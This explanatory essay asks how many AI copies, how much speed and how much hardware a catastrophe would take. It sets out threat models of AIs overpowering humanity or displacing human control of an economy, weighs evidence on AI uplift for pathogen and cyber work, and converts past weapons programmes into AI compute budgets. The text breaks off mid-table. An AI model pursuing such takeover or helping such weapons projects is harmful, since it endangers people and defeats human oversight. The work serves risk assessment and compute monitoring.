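# Does catastrophic AI need many fast copies, or is one model enough?

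## What is the difference between one AI model and many running copies of it?

An AI model is a file of numbers, and a copy of the model is one run of that file on a computer. The distinction matters because writers who take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously disagree about how much AI it would take. Some picture a single brilliant system, and the best-known version of this view is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper that sets out to refute him, summarizes his core claim roughly as saying that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence over all others gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and settles the fate of the world. Others picture a large workforce of AIs. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than capable people could overpower humanity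 if hundreds of millions of them worked together.

The number of copies needed for a catastrophe affects whether people could notice the danger by monitoring computing hardware. A very large workforce of copies would occupy many data centres, which outsiders can find. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates the chip fleets of the five largest developers from their power disclosures and financial filings. A handful of copies would fit in one room, so if a handful is enough, a survey of large data centres could miss the dangerous activity altogether.

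### Models, copies and units of computing

Developers train a *model* by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, until the outputs are good. After training, the weights are stored as an ordinary file. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a 2026 phone. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost.

A *copy*, or instance, is one running process of the model, with its own stream of input and output. Two people using the same chatbot at the same moment are using two copies. Copies can share one set of weights in a server's memory, so a million copies do not require a million sets of weights. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the number of GPT-5 copies running at any one time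 in August 2025 at around 200,000. This figure is a guess in a footnote, with no calculation shown.

Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), points out that today's models can read several books within seconds. Models write more slowly because they normally produce one token at a time.

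Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and usually compare hardware to Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, and uses that rate to convert other chips into *H100-equivalents*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents available to it at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit doesn't account for a chip's memory or the speed at which data moves through it, and either can limit how many copies the chip serves.

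*Training compute* is the computation a developer uses once, to produce the model. The European Union's AI Act sets a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) discusses at length. One H100 running at its full rated speed would take about 160 years to perform that much computation. *Inference compute* is the computation used each time the model runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and about half for research and development, which includes training.

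### Whether a million copies are one AI or a million

Copies of a model have more in common than even twins do. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can duplicate a running AI's memory state along with its code, so a new copy starts with everything the original had learned. Operators can also pause a copy and resume it later without loss. A firm with one good AI engineer needs only more chips to get a thousand more, without having to find and train each one.

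Whether to count models or copies depends on the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran one to three top AIs in a million copies, the world would contain "basically 10 minds". He is counting sets of values, which seems right for judging whose interests prevail, but the number of copies matters for how much work gets done. Yudkowsky and Soares caution in their supplement against equating a copy with a person, since a copy might be far more capable than any human.

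Genewein and colleagues also allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. "One AI" can therefore mean one model running as a million copies, in which case "lone genius" and "workforce" describe the same machines. The disagreement matters for hardware only when "one" means one copy or a few.

### Number, speed and quality

"Scale" can refer to how many copies of a model run, how fast each one works, or how good its thinking is, and these can vary separately. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes all three in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses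 in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate.

Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge because they run on the same weights. More copies supply more hours of work, but they add knowledge only to the extent that they go on to learn different things. The number of copies is easily confused with how much they know, as when Fortune (2026) reported the image of a country with "the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners".

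Bostrom named an extreme form of each quantity. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, reproduce his definitions:

- A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
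- A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

The definition of the collective form sets a high standard for what the group achieves, so a million copies answering a million unrelated customers do not meet it.

Ten copies of a model and one copy running ten times as fast write the same amount of text per hour, but they are not equally good at every task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that a group gains only where its members can work on parts of the task side by side, and that communication takes up some of the gain. In the guide's example, a person searching the internet for one fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people at normal speed finish only somewhat sooner than one. The guide infers that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group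 at anything the group can do. It considers a possible exception, that people in a group bring different knowledge, and answers that one fast system could try different approaches in turn. Copies of a single model would also differ less from one another than people do, so they would gain less from diversity.

Quality is harder to measure, and according to the guide, nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Bostrom compares differences in quality to the gap between humans and other animals. Neither a thousand chimpanzees nor one chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster would invent algebra.

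Bostrom also held that the three forms converge, since any of them could eventually build the other two. In his terms, they therefore have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do itself. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further by treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as the same thing, on the ground that an AGI could achieve all three forms. It distinguishes both from human-level AI because it holds that humans have only some of the abilities an AGI would have. Even if the three forms converge in the long run, which one comes first still matters to someone who monitors hardware, because it determines how many chips are running while there is still time to respond.

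### The arithmetic that connects copies to hardware

One identity links copies to chips:

**compute per second = number of copies × tokens per second per copy × compute per token**

If a million copies of a model each produce 100 tokens a second, each writes 75 words a second, about thirty times the pace of ordinary speech and within Amodei's range. Assuming the model uses 500 billion weights for every token and performs two operations per weight, a common rule of thumb, each token takes 10^12 FLOP. The million copies then need 10^6 × 10^2 × 10^12 = 10^20 FLOP per second. An H100 supplies about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they need about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Three hundred million copies would need 15 million, about the whole world's stock at the start of 2026.

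These inputs are round assumptions, and the result is a minimum because chips seldom reach their rated speed. At a tenth of that speed, the million copies would need 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A single copy running at the assumed speed uses only 5% of one H100's rated computing capacity, but its 500 billion weights, at one byte each, do not fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. Even one copy therefore needs at least seven chips, and most of their computing capacity sits idle unless other copies share them.

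With total compute fixed, increasing one factor means reducing another. The same 10^20 FLOP per second could run 100,000 copies at ten times the speed, or 100,000 copies of a model ten times as large. Real chips don't allow every such trade, and speed has limits that more hardware doesn't remove. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman says the owner of the hardware can also stop running copies for a while and use the chips to train a larger model.

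Users can also get better results by letting a model use more tokens to reason about each problem. The Forethought essay calculates that if inference compute per task rises a hundredfold, the same hardware serves 1% as many tasks. The number of copies need not fall, since a copy that reasons a hundred times longer is still one copy, but the copies finish less work in a day. A count of copies therefore means little unless we know how long they reason to produce each result.

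Quality does not appear in the identity. Compute per token is a rough stand-in for it, since larger models tend to be better, but the compute needed for a given quality changes from year to year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency at inference improves about threefold a year for models with public weights, and they call that estimate conservative. If the trend held for three years, a model as good as the one in the example would need a twenty-seventh of the compute, and its million copies would run on fewer than 2,000 H100-equivalents. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further without changing that count. Genewein and colleagues also caution that more advanced AIs may need much more compute, especially where they compete with one another, as in cyber-defence.

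### How many copies a catastrophe needs

A catastrophe here means either mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the world's affairs. This is close to what Karnofsky calls "defeat", in which people could "all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He leaves out subtler harms such as manipulation. The definition here is somewhat wider than his because it also covers an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity but left the survivors in charge.

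The number of copies needed depends on the outcome. Amodei first worries that his imagined country might dominate the world, and he describes its population dividing up cyber operations, weapons research, diplomacy and other work. His second worry is that terrorists might use "some of the people" in it to become far more destructive, which could take very few copies.

The number of copies needed for the same outcome also depends on how good each copy is. Suppose a dangerous project depends on solving one hard technical problem, which a weak model solves once in a thousand attempts and a strong one solves half the time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To reach a 95% chance, the weak model needs about 3,000 attempts and the strong one needs five.

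Using fewer copies does not always take less hardware. If the strong model uses 100 times as much compute per attempt, its five attempts use as much as 500 of the weak model's, and the strong model still needs less compute overall. At 1,000 times as much, they use as much as 5,000 weak attempts, and the weak copies need less. The formula also assumes that somebody can pick out the one good answer among thousands of bad ones, and that *p* is above zero. A model that cannot solve the problem at all gains nothing from further attempts.

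## Which catastrophes need one good design, and which need sustained work?

In a *design-type catastrophe*, the AI contributes something it has to produce only once, such as a plan or a blueprint. In an *execution-type catastrophe*, it contributes continuous work by many copies, often against opponents who respond. The labels only describe where the AI's work goes, and most real cases contain some of each. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how falling AI prices could spread dangerous abilities, makes a related distinction between AI that helps people obtain or design weapons and superintelligent AI that is itself the attacker.

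A few chips can do the same search for a design as many chips, but more slowly. Suppose the search takes 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each on the large model from the earlier arithmetic, which uses 10^12 FLOP per token, for a total of 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s would finish it in a week at full rated speed, or in about ten weeks at a tenth of that speed.

Sustained work uses compute for as long as it lasts. The million copies in the earlier example would occupy at least 50,000 H100s the whole time, and over a year they would use about 300,000 times as much compute as the search. The figure of 1,000 attempts for the search is invented, but the gap would still be large if the real number were many times higher.

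### Four tests for sorting a case

1. *Can people reuse the result?* A working piece of code costs almost nothing to copy, so the AI can stop once it has written it. A company's customers will have new questions tomorrow.
2. *Does anyone respond while the plan is under way?* An opponent who adapts makes old answers useless, so the AI has to keep finding new ones, and find them in time.
3. *Must many things happen at once?* If so, the plan needs many copies or very fast ones. If the steps can happen in any order, one copy can get to them in turn.
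4. *How much of the work is physical?* Extra copies don't make cells grow faster or carry equipment into a building, and neighbours, suppliers or police may notice physical work.

A catastrophe needs one good design rather than sustained work when people can reuse the result, nobody fights back, and the steps can be done one after another. What the plan needs besides AI depends on how much of it is physical work. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI adds most to weapons whose main obstacle is expertise. A nuclear programme with free expert advice would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. The essay considers expertise the larger obstacle for biological weapons and almost the only one for cyberattacks.

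### Finding a software flaw, and running a long intrusion

Finding a software flaw is close to a pure design problem. The AI has to find one mistake in a program and a way to exploit it. It also has a good *verifier*, a test that can tell a good answer from a bad one without already having the answer, because it can run the program on a private machine and see whether the attack works. Anyone who has the attack can use it against every computer running the same unpatched version. One slow copy could in principle find the flaw, but more copies would search more programs, and speed matters if the vendor is looking for the same mistake.

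A flaw alone does not cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Someone has to use it against systems that people's lives depend on, and then do the sustained work of keeping those systems down while engineers try to restore them.

In a long intrusion campaign, attackers stay inside networks for weeks or months. Defenders look for them, change passwords and disconnect machines, so each step depends on what the defenders did last. An attacker who wants power stations, banks and hospitals to fail in the same hour also has to be ready in all of them at once. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that AI will help find flaws and attack vulnerable targets with swarms of agents. It expects the attacker to have the advantage against old, badly maintained systems, but leaves open who would win where AIs also do the defending. Very little of the campaign is physical, so computing hardware would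 be one of its main costs, and the number and speed of the AI copies would matter throughout.

### Mass persuasion and control of an economy

A slogan or a forged recording needs only one good design, because the people who believe it spread it themselves. Talking with each person individually takes sustained work. Suppose an AI talks with each of 100 million people for half an hour over one week, writing 3,000 tokens per conversation. About 300,000 conversations would be under way at any moment. Generating the text on the same large model would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That would occupy about 250 H100s for the week at full rated speed, or 2,500 at a tenth of that speed. OpenAI had about 700 times the larger number at the end of 2025. Sustained work can therefore require many copies at once and still use little hardware, and ordinary fraud or disinformation campaigns would use far less.

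One conversation is also a weak form of control. Rival campaigns, journalists and friends argue against what the AI says, and the rivals may use AIs too. Persuasion would be catastrophic only if it led to a change that people could not later reverse. To cause such a change, an AI would have to keep persuading people or use brief influence to gain something more durable, such as legal powers or command of an army.

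The displacement of human control across an economy fits the execution type most closely. AIs take over so much of the work of firms, governments and armies that people can no longer take the decisions back. No single result can be reused to finish the job, because the work has to be done every day in every sector at once. Amodei's 50 million AIs, at the pace and model size assumed above, would need at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the world's stock at the start of 2026. Much of this work is also physical, so the AIs would need robots or people who follow their instructions. They might meet no resistance at first, since the owners of firms might hand over the work willingly.

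### A novel pathogen: how far a design gets

Engineered disease is the usual example of a catastrophe that needs only one design, because a contagious agent makes its own copies. If the design worked and somebody released the agent, the AI would not need to do any further work.

Biological design on a computer can be quick. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed 92 candidate nanobodies (small antibody-like molecules) against variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents did in a few days what would take a human researcher weeks or months, and the core planning took one or two hours. Scientists at the research institute Biohub then had to make and test the molecules, and several showed promise. The agents did not know what equipment the laboratory had, and sometimes suggested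 impractical experiments.

In a harder test, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. They built 285 of the designs and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The design stage does not seem to require the largest models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* attributes results of this kind to relatively lightweight models with further training on biological data.

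People disagree about how new those viruses were. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with an academic background in viruses of bacteria, argues that the designs stay close to a virus the model had been trained on in many versions. The post compares them to the variation a language model might produce on a famous poem it has memorized. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found no published study in which an AI designed a novel human pathogen and experiments confirmed it. They also point out that a new sequence is not necessarily harmful.

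A second difficulty is that the researchers learned which 16 designs worked only by building all 285. At that success rate, about one in eighteen, a team would have to build and test about 50 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone searching for software flaws can easily check each candidate on a computer, but these designs need laboratory tests. For an agent meant to harm people, no safe or lawful version of that test exists. Finding "one good design" is therefore partly physical work, even before anybody tries to produce it in quantity.

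### Whether a beginner can do the laboratory work

Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. If lacking it is the main barrier, a chatbot's instructions will not get a beginner far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public randomized trial on the question. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

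For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked alone, four hours a day, in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded at all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

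Too few people succeeded for the trial to provide much evidence about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no help, and probably rules out a gain of more than about 2.6-fold.

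The models did seem to help with the early stages. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people who had the models were more likely to get that far, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. But participants had only eight weeks and no colleagues to ask, and as paid volunteers they may have been less motivated than someone determined to succeed.

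### Whether later models, experts or robots close the gap

The trial's records support the view that later models might have done better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on choosing the right materials and method, the part of the DNA task that needs only a computer. Of the 60 people with AI help who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that many of these had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the hands-on work with a combination that could have succeeded, and 12 of them did succeed.

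That puts success at the hands-on step as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench, so the true figure could be lower. Still, a good part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice on a digital problem. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

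Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer make. This method works for questions that researchers can put to a model again, but it cannot show how a beginner would do in a laboratory today. Results for digital and physical tasks have already diverged. Chan and colleagues report that early tests, including OpenAI's 100-person test of GPT-4, found little gain from AI even in written answers. By 2026, beginners with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

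Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the result a mid-2025 snapshot and proposes running new trials of this kind about twice a year. The author adds that the result may understate what AI can do outside the trial, because people take time to learn to use the models well and developers take time to build better tools on top of them.

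Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than novices, since they can ask precise questions and recognize a wrong answer. Specialists already have the basic skills and would gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting. On a virology troubleshooting test, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. There is least evidence about the users who cause most concern. METR says that trials of whether AI helps teams of experts with novel designs have yet to be done and will be much harder to run.

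Robots could do some of the skilled manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a laboratory check in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA successfully. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a larger case. OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, helped design more than 36,000 experiments on making a protein cheaply. After six months and six rounds, the cost had fallen to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients.

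That project needed thousands of experiments to improve one harmless process, rather than a single design that worked the first time. It also depended on a commercial laboratory whose staff knew what they were making. Automation can remove the need for a trained experimenter, but the work then passes through a company that can refuse it. Transformer adds that protein synthesis and similar tasks still involve too many steps for full automation.

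### What a plan needs after the laboratory

A group that succeeded in the laboratory would still have to manage logistics and release. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway, but the attack was far less deadly than the one it had planned. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes this to a lack of expertise, since the cult had plenty of money, and infers that an AI adviser would have made the cult much more dangerous. Others take the cult's failures as evidence that each stage has its own difficulties, which remain even when the earlier stages succeed. Both could be right if a good adviser helps at every stage but cannot do the physical work.

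The US Government Accountability Office reached a similar view of AI-assisted plans for other kinds of attack. Its investigators judged the plans largely viable but said success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the AI supplied, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

Forecasters also seem to doubt that laboratory skill is the only obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI gave beginners a fivefold gain in laboratory skill. If skill were the only obstacle, one would expect an outbreak to be closer to five times as likely. Lack of motive explains part of the difference. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000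 new PhDs in biology and related sciences every year and that biological attacks remain extremely rare.

On present evidence, a design alone is therefore not enough for a pathogen. The later stages take far more people, equipment and time than the first, but very little computing. The heaviest user in the trial by Hong and colleagues went through about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which is about 12 minutes of one H100's rated capacity on the large model assumed above. A single copy could advise one team every day for years and would still be idle most of the time.

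| Case | What the AI supplies | Do copies or speed matter? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel pathogen | A design, then advice to the people who build it | Hardly; the quality of the model matters more | A laboratory, materials, skilled hands or robots, physical tests, and somebody willing to release it |
| Software flaw | One flaw and a way to exploit it | They shorten the search, which helps if the vendor is also looking | Somebody to use it on systems that lives depend on |
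| Long intrusion campaign | Constant decisions inside many networks | Both, because defenders respond and targets may have to fail together | Hardware for as long as the campaign lasts |
| Mass persuasion | A message, then individual conversations | Copies do, though about 2,500 H100s could reach 100 million people in a week | Access to the audience, and a way to make the effect last |
| Displacement of human control across an economy | Most of the daily work and decisions | Copies above all; 50 million would need at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents | Robots or cooperative people, and owners who hand over control |

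## How many people did past weapons programmes need, and what would that be in AI labour?

Several governments have run secret programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, and their staff numbers give a rough measure of how much work such a project takes. An AI model could supply only the thinking, so the number of people who mainly did thinking work matters more here than the total staff.

### The Manhattan Project

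The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein found that figure in a once-secret report on the project's personnel (*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, 2013). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000. The project had barely begun hiring in late 1942.

The Manhattan Project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, a figure Wellerstein read off a graph in the same report. This total is much larger than the peak workforce because workers kept leaving. Construction crews lost about a fifth of their people every month at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired around 485,000 people by August 1945, when the war ended. He applied one average turnover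 rate to every site and month, although the real rates varied a great deal. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a figure of more than 500,000 people over five years.

Peak employment is a better guide to the amount of work than the total number of people employed, since twelve people who each hold the same job in turn for a month do one person-year of work between them. If employment had stayed at its peak for the roughly two and three-quarter years from late 1942 to August 1945, the project would have used about 345,000 person-years, so the true figure must be lower.

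Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most by Wellerstein's estimate, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Not all of them were scientists; a short popular account from Norwich University says that several hundred scientists went there. Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* refers to thousands of scientists across the country. Even 10,000 scientists and engineers would have made up only 8% of the peak workforce. Most of the other workers built or operated the plants.

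### The Soviet biological programme

Scientists made up a much larger share of the staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme began in 1928, and Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty that banned such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes the expanded programme as 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

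Most of the staff figures come from Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, he said that Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. He put the whole Soviet bioweapons programme at about 70,000, including roughly 15,000 under the defence ministry and 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. The Federation of American Scientists puts the programme's peak much lower, at 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 military and civilian institutions. Part of the gap may be due to differences in who was counted, since many of the sites also did civilian work.

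Historians cannot confirm the staff numbers from official records, because Russia still keeps those records secret. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that outsiders' knowledge comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, and that even its managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. Alibek was well placed to know Biopreparat's own numbers but presumably knew less about the defence ministry's.

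The figure of 9,000 scientists and engineers probably overstates the effort that went into weapons. The Federation of American Scientists says Biopreparat's staff was split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. If the scientists and engineers were split the same way, about 4,500 worked on weapons.

A large scientific staff did not guarantee results either. The expansion was meant to improve the weapons with the new techniques of molecular genetics, but Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the stockpiles still contained only genetically unmodified strains. Zilinskas adds that some military officials in the late 1960s had dismissed the older programme as ineffective.

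### South Africa's nuclear programme

South Africa's government allowed secret research on nuclear explosives from 1971 and cancelled the programme in 1989, when it had a small arsenal. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the programme could make only one or two weapons a year at its peak. It also cites the man widely believed to have led the work in the 1970s, who said only three engineers did the early ballistics research and theoretical studies.

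About 400 people eventually worked directly on the weapons, in two organisations. This figure comes from a survey of former staff described in Nautilus Institute's *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation* (2011). Of the 118 who returned the questionnaire, 87% had some education beyond school, 53% had university degrees and 11% had doctorates. The researcher found respondents through an informal list that former colleagues kept, so the respondents may not be typical of the 400.

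The 400 include the designers and the people who assembled the weapons, but the survey left out everyone who worked on the programme indirectly, including the staff of the corporation that enriched the uranium and the employees of outside suppliers. The programme could move only as fast as this wider industry, because although the team had built a device without its nuclear core by mid-1977, the enrichment plant did not produce enough uranium for a core until the second half of 1979. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that the same thing has happened in other countries.

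### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, tried to measure the design work separately by asking two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public information alone. It wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The three had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

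The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The final draft report came in December 1966, after three person-years of work. The weapon was never built, but in April 1967 the designers "tested" it on paper. National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified documents, reports that one of the laboratory's weapons designers later told the physicists that its explosive force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

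Two thousand people working at Los Alamos for the whole two and three-quarter years would have put in 5,500 person-years, about 1,800 times the three physicists' total of three. The comparison is unfair to Los Alamos because its staff also did experiments, built the first bombs and began without knowing whether a bomb would work. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as saying that the big secret was "that the thing went off". The three physicists knew that from the start and had two decades of published research to read.

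Other features of the experiment could raise or lower the estimate. The physicists chose the more sophisticated of two approaches, partly because it interested them more, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. But they were also unusually able, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested they could not.

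The experiment's report also estimated some of the costs that would come after the design. An appendix put the cost of a facility to produce the nuclear material at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it, including the pay of several hundred people. Running the facility for one year would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labour as the design did, in addition to the labour of building it.

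### Converting person-years into tokens

To compare these programmes with AI, we need a *person-year equivalent*, the AI output judged to match one skilled person's thinking work over a year. The calculation below assumes 1,000 scientists working for three years. Los Alamos had roughly that many scientists, with estimates ranging from several hundred to a couple of thousand.

1. *Tokens in a person-year.* Suppose that a copy of a model matches a scientist's thinking by producing 10 tokens a second. A working year of 2,000 hours has 7.2 million seconds, so one person-year is 72 million tokens.
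2. *Tokens for the project.* A thousand scientists working for three years put in 3,000 person-years, which is 216 billion tokens.
3. *Tokens from one server.* Suppose that a server produces 10,000 tokens a second, adding together all the copies it runs. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the server makes about 315 billion tokens a year.
4. *Time on one server.* Dividing 216 billion by 315 billion gives 0.69 years, or about 250 days.

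One server can replace so many people because it runs 1,000 copies at once, each at 10 tokens a second. Each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year instead of a person's 2,000, so it does about 4.4 person-years of work in a year. The whole project also needs fewer tokens than the 300 billion in the earlier example of mass persuasion.

The rate of 10 tokens a second is a convention, since nobody can measure how many tokens a year of scientific thought contains. It equals about 450 words a minute, three times the pace of ordinary speech. Over a working year, that would fill 540 books of 100,000 words. No scientist writes that much, so most of the tokens must represent private reasoning, rough drafts and calculations.

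The only measured rate available is lower than the assumed one. In the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, the heaviest user of the models used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks of four-hour days. If those were five-day weeks, the same rate over 2,000 hours would come to about 17.5 million tokens, a quarter of the assumed figure. But that person wanted advice and still did some of the thinking, so we can't tell from the trial how many tokens it would take to replace a scientist.

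The server's speed of 10,000 tokens a second is also an assumption. It is optimistic because it is about 60% of the full rated speed, which is about 16,000 tokens a second for eight H100 chips running the large model used in the earlier arithmetic. At a tenth of the rated speed, the server would produce 1,600 tokens a second and the project would take a little over four years.

### If real work uses far more tokens

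AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, use tokens in ways that the conversion leaves out. An agent repeatedly rereads its notes and instructions, reasons at length before it acts, abandons failed attempts and checks its results. If that makes it use 10 times as many tokens as the scientists' 216 billion, the project needs about seven servers for a year. At 1,000 times, it needs about 690 servers, or 5,500 H100s at eight to a server. That is a large purchase for a private group, but only about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

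The table applies the same conversion to the historical programmes. A server-year is one server running for a year. The estimates for Los Alamos, South Africa and Biopreparat are deliberately high, because they assume that each programme had its full staff throughout. They cover 18 years of direct weapons work in South Africa and Biopreparat's 18 years from 1974 to 1992. The Los Alamos estimate counts all staff as thinkers.

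| Programme | Thinking work, in person-years | Tokens at 10 a second | Server time | With 10 times the tokens | With 1,000 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country design | 3 | 216 million | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 250 days |
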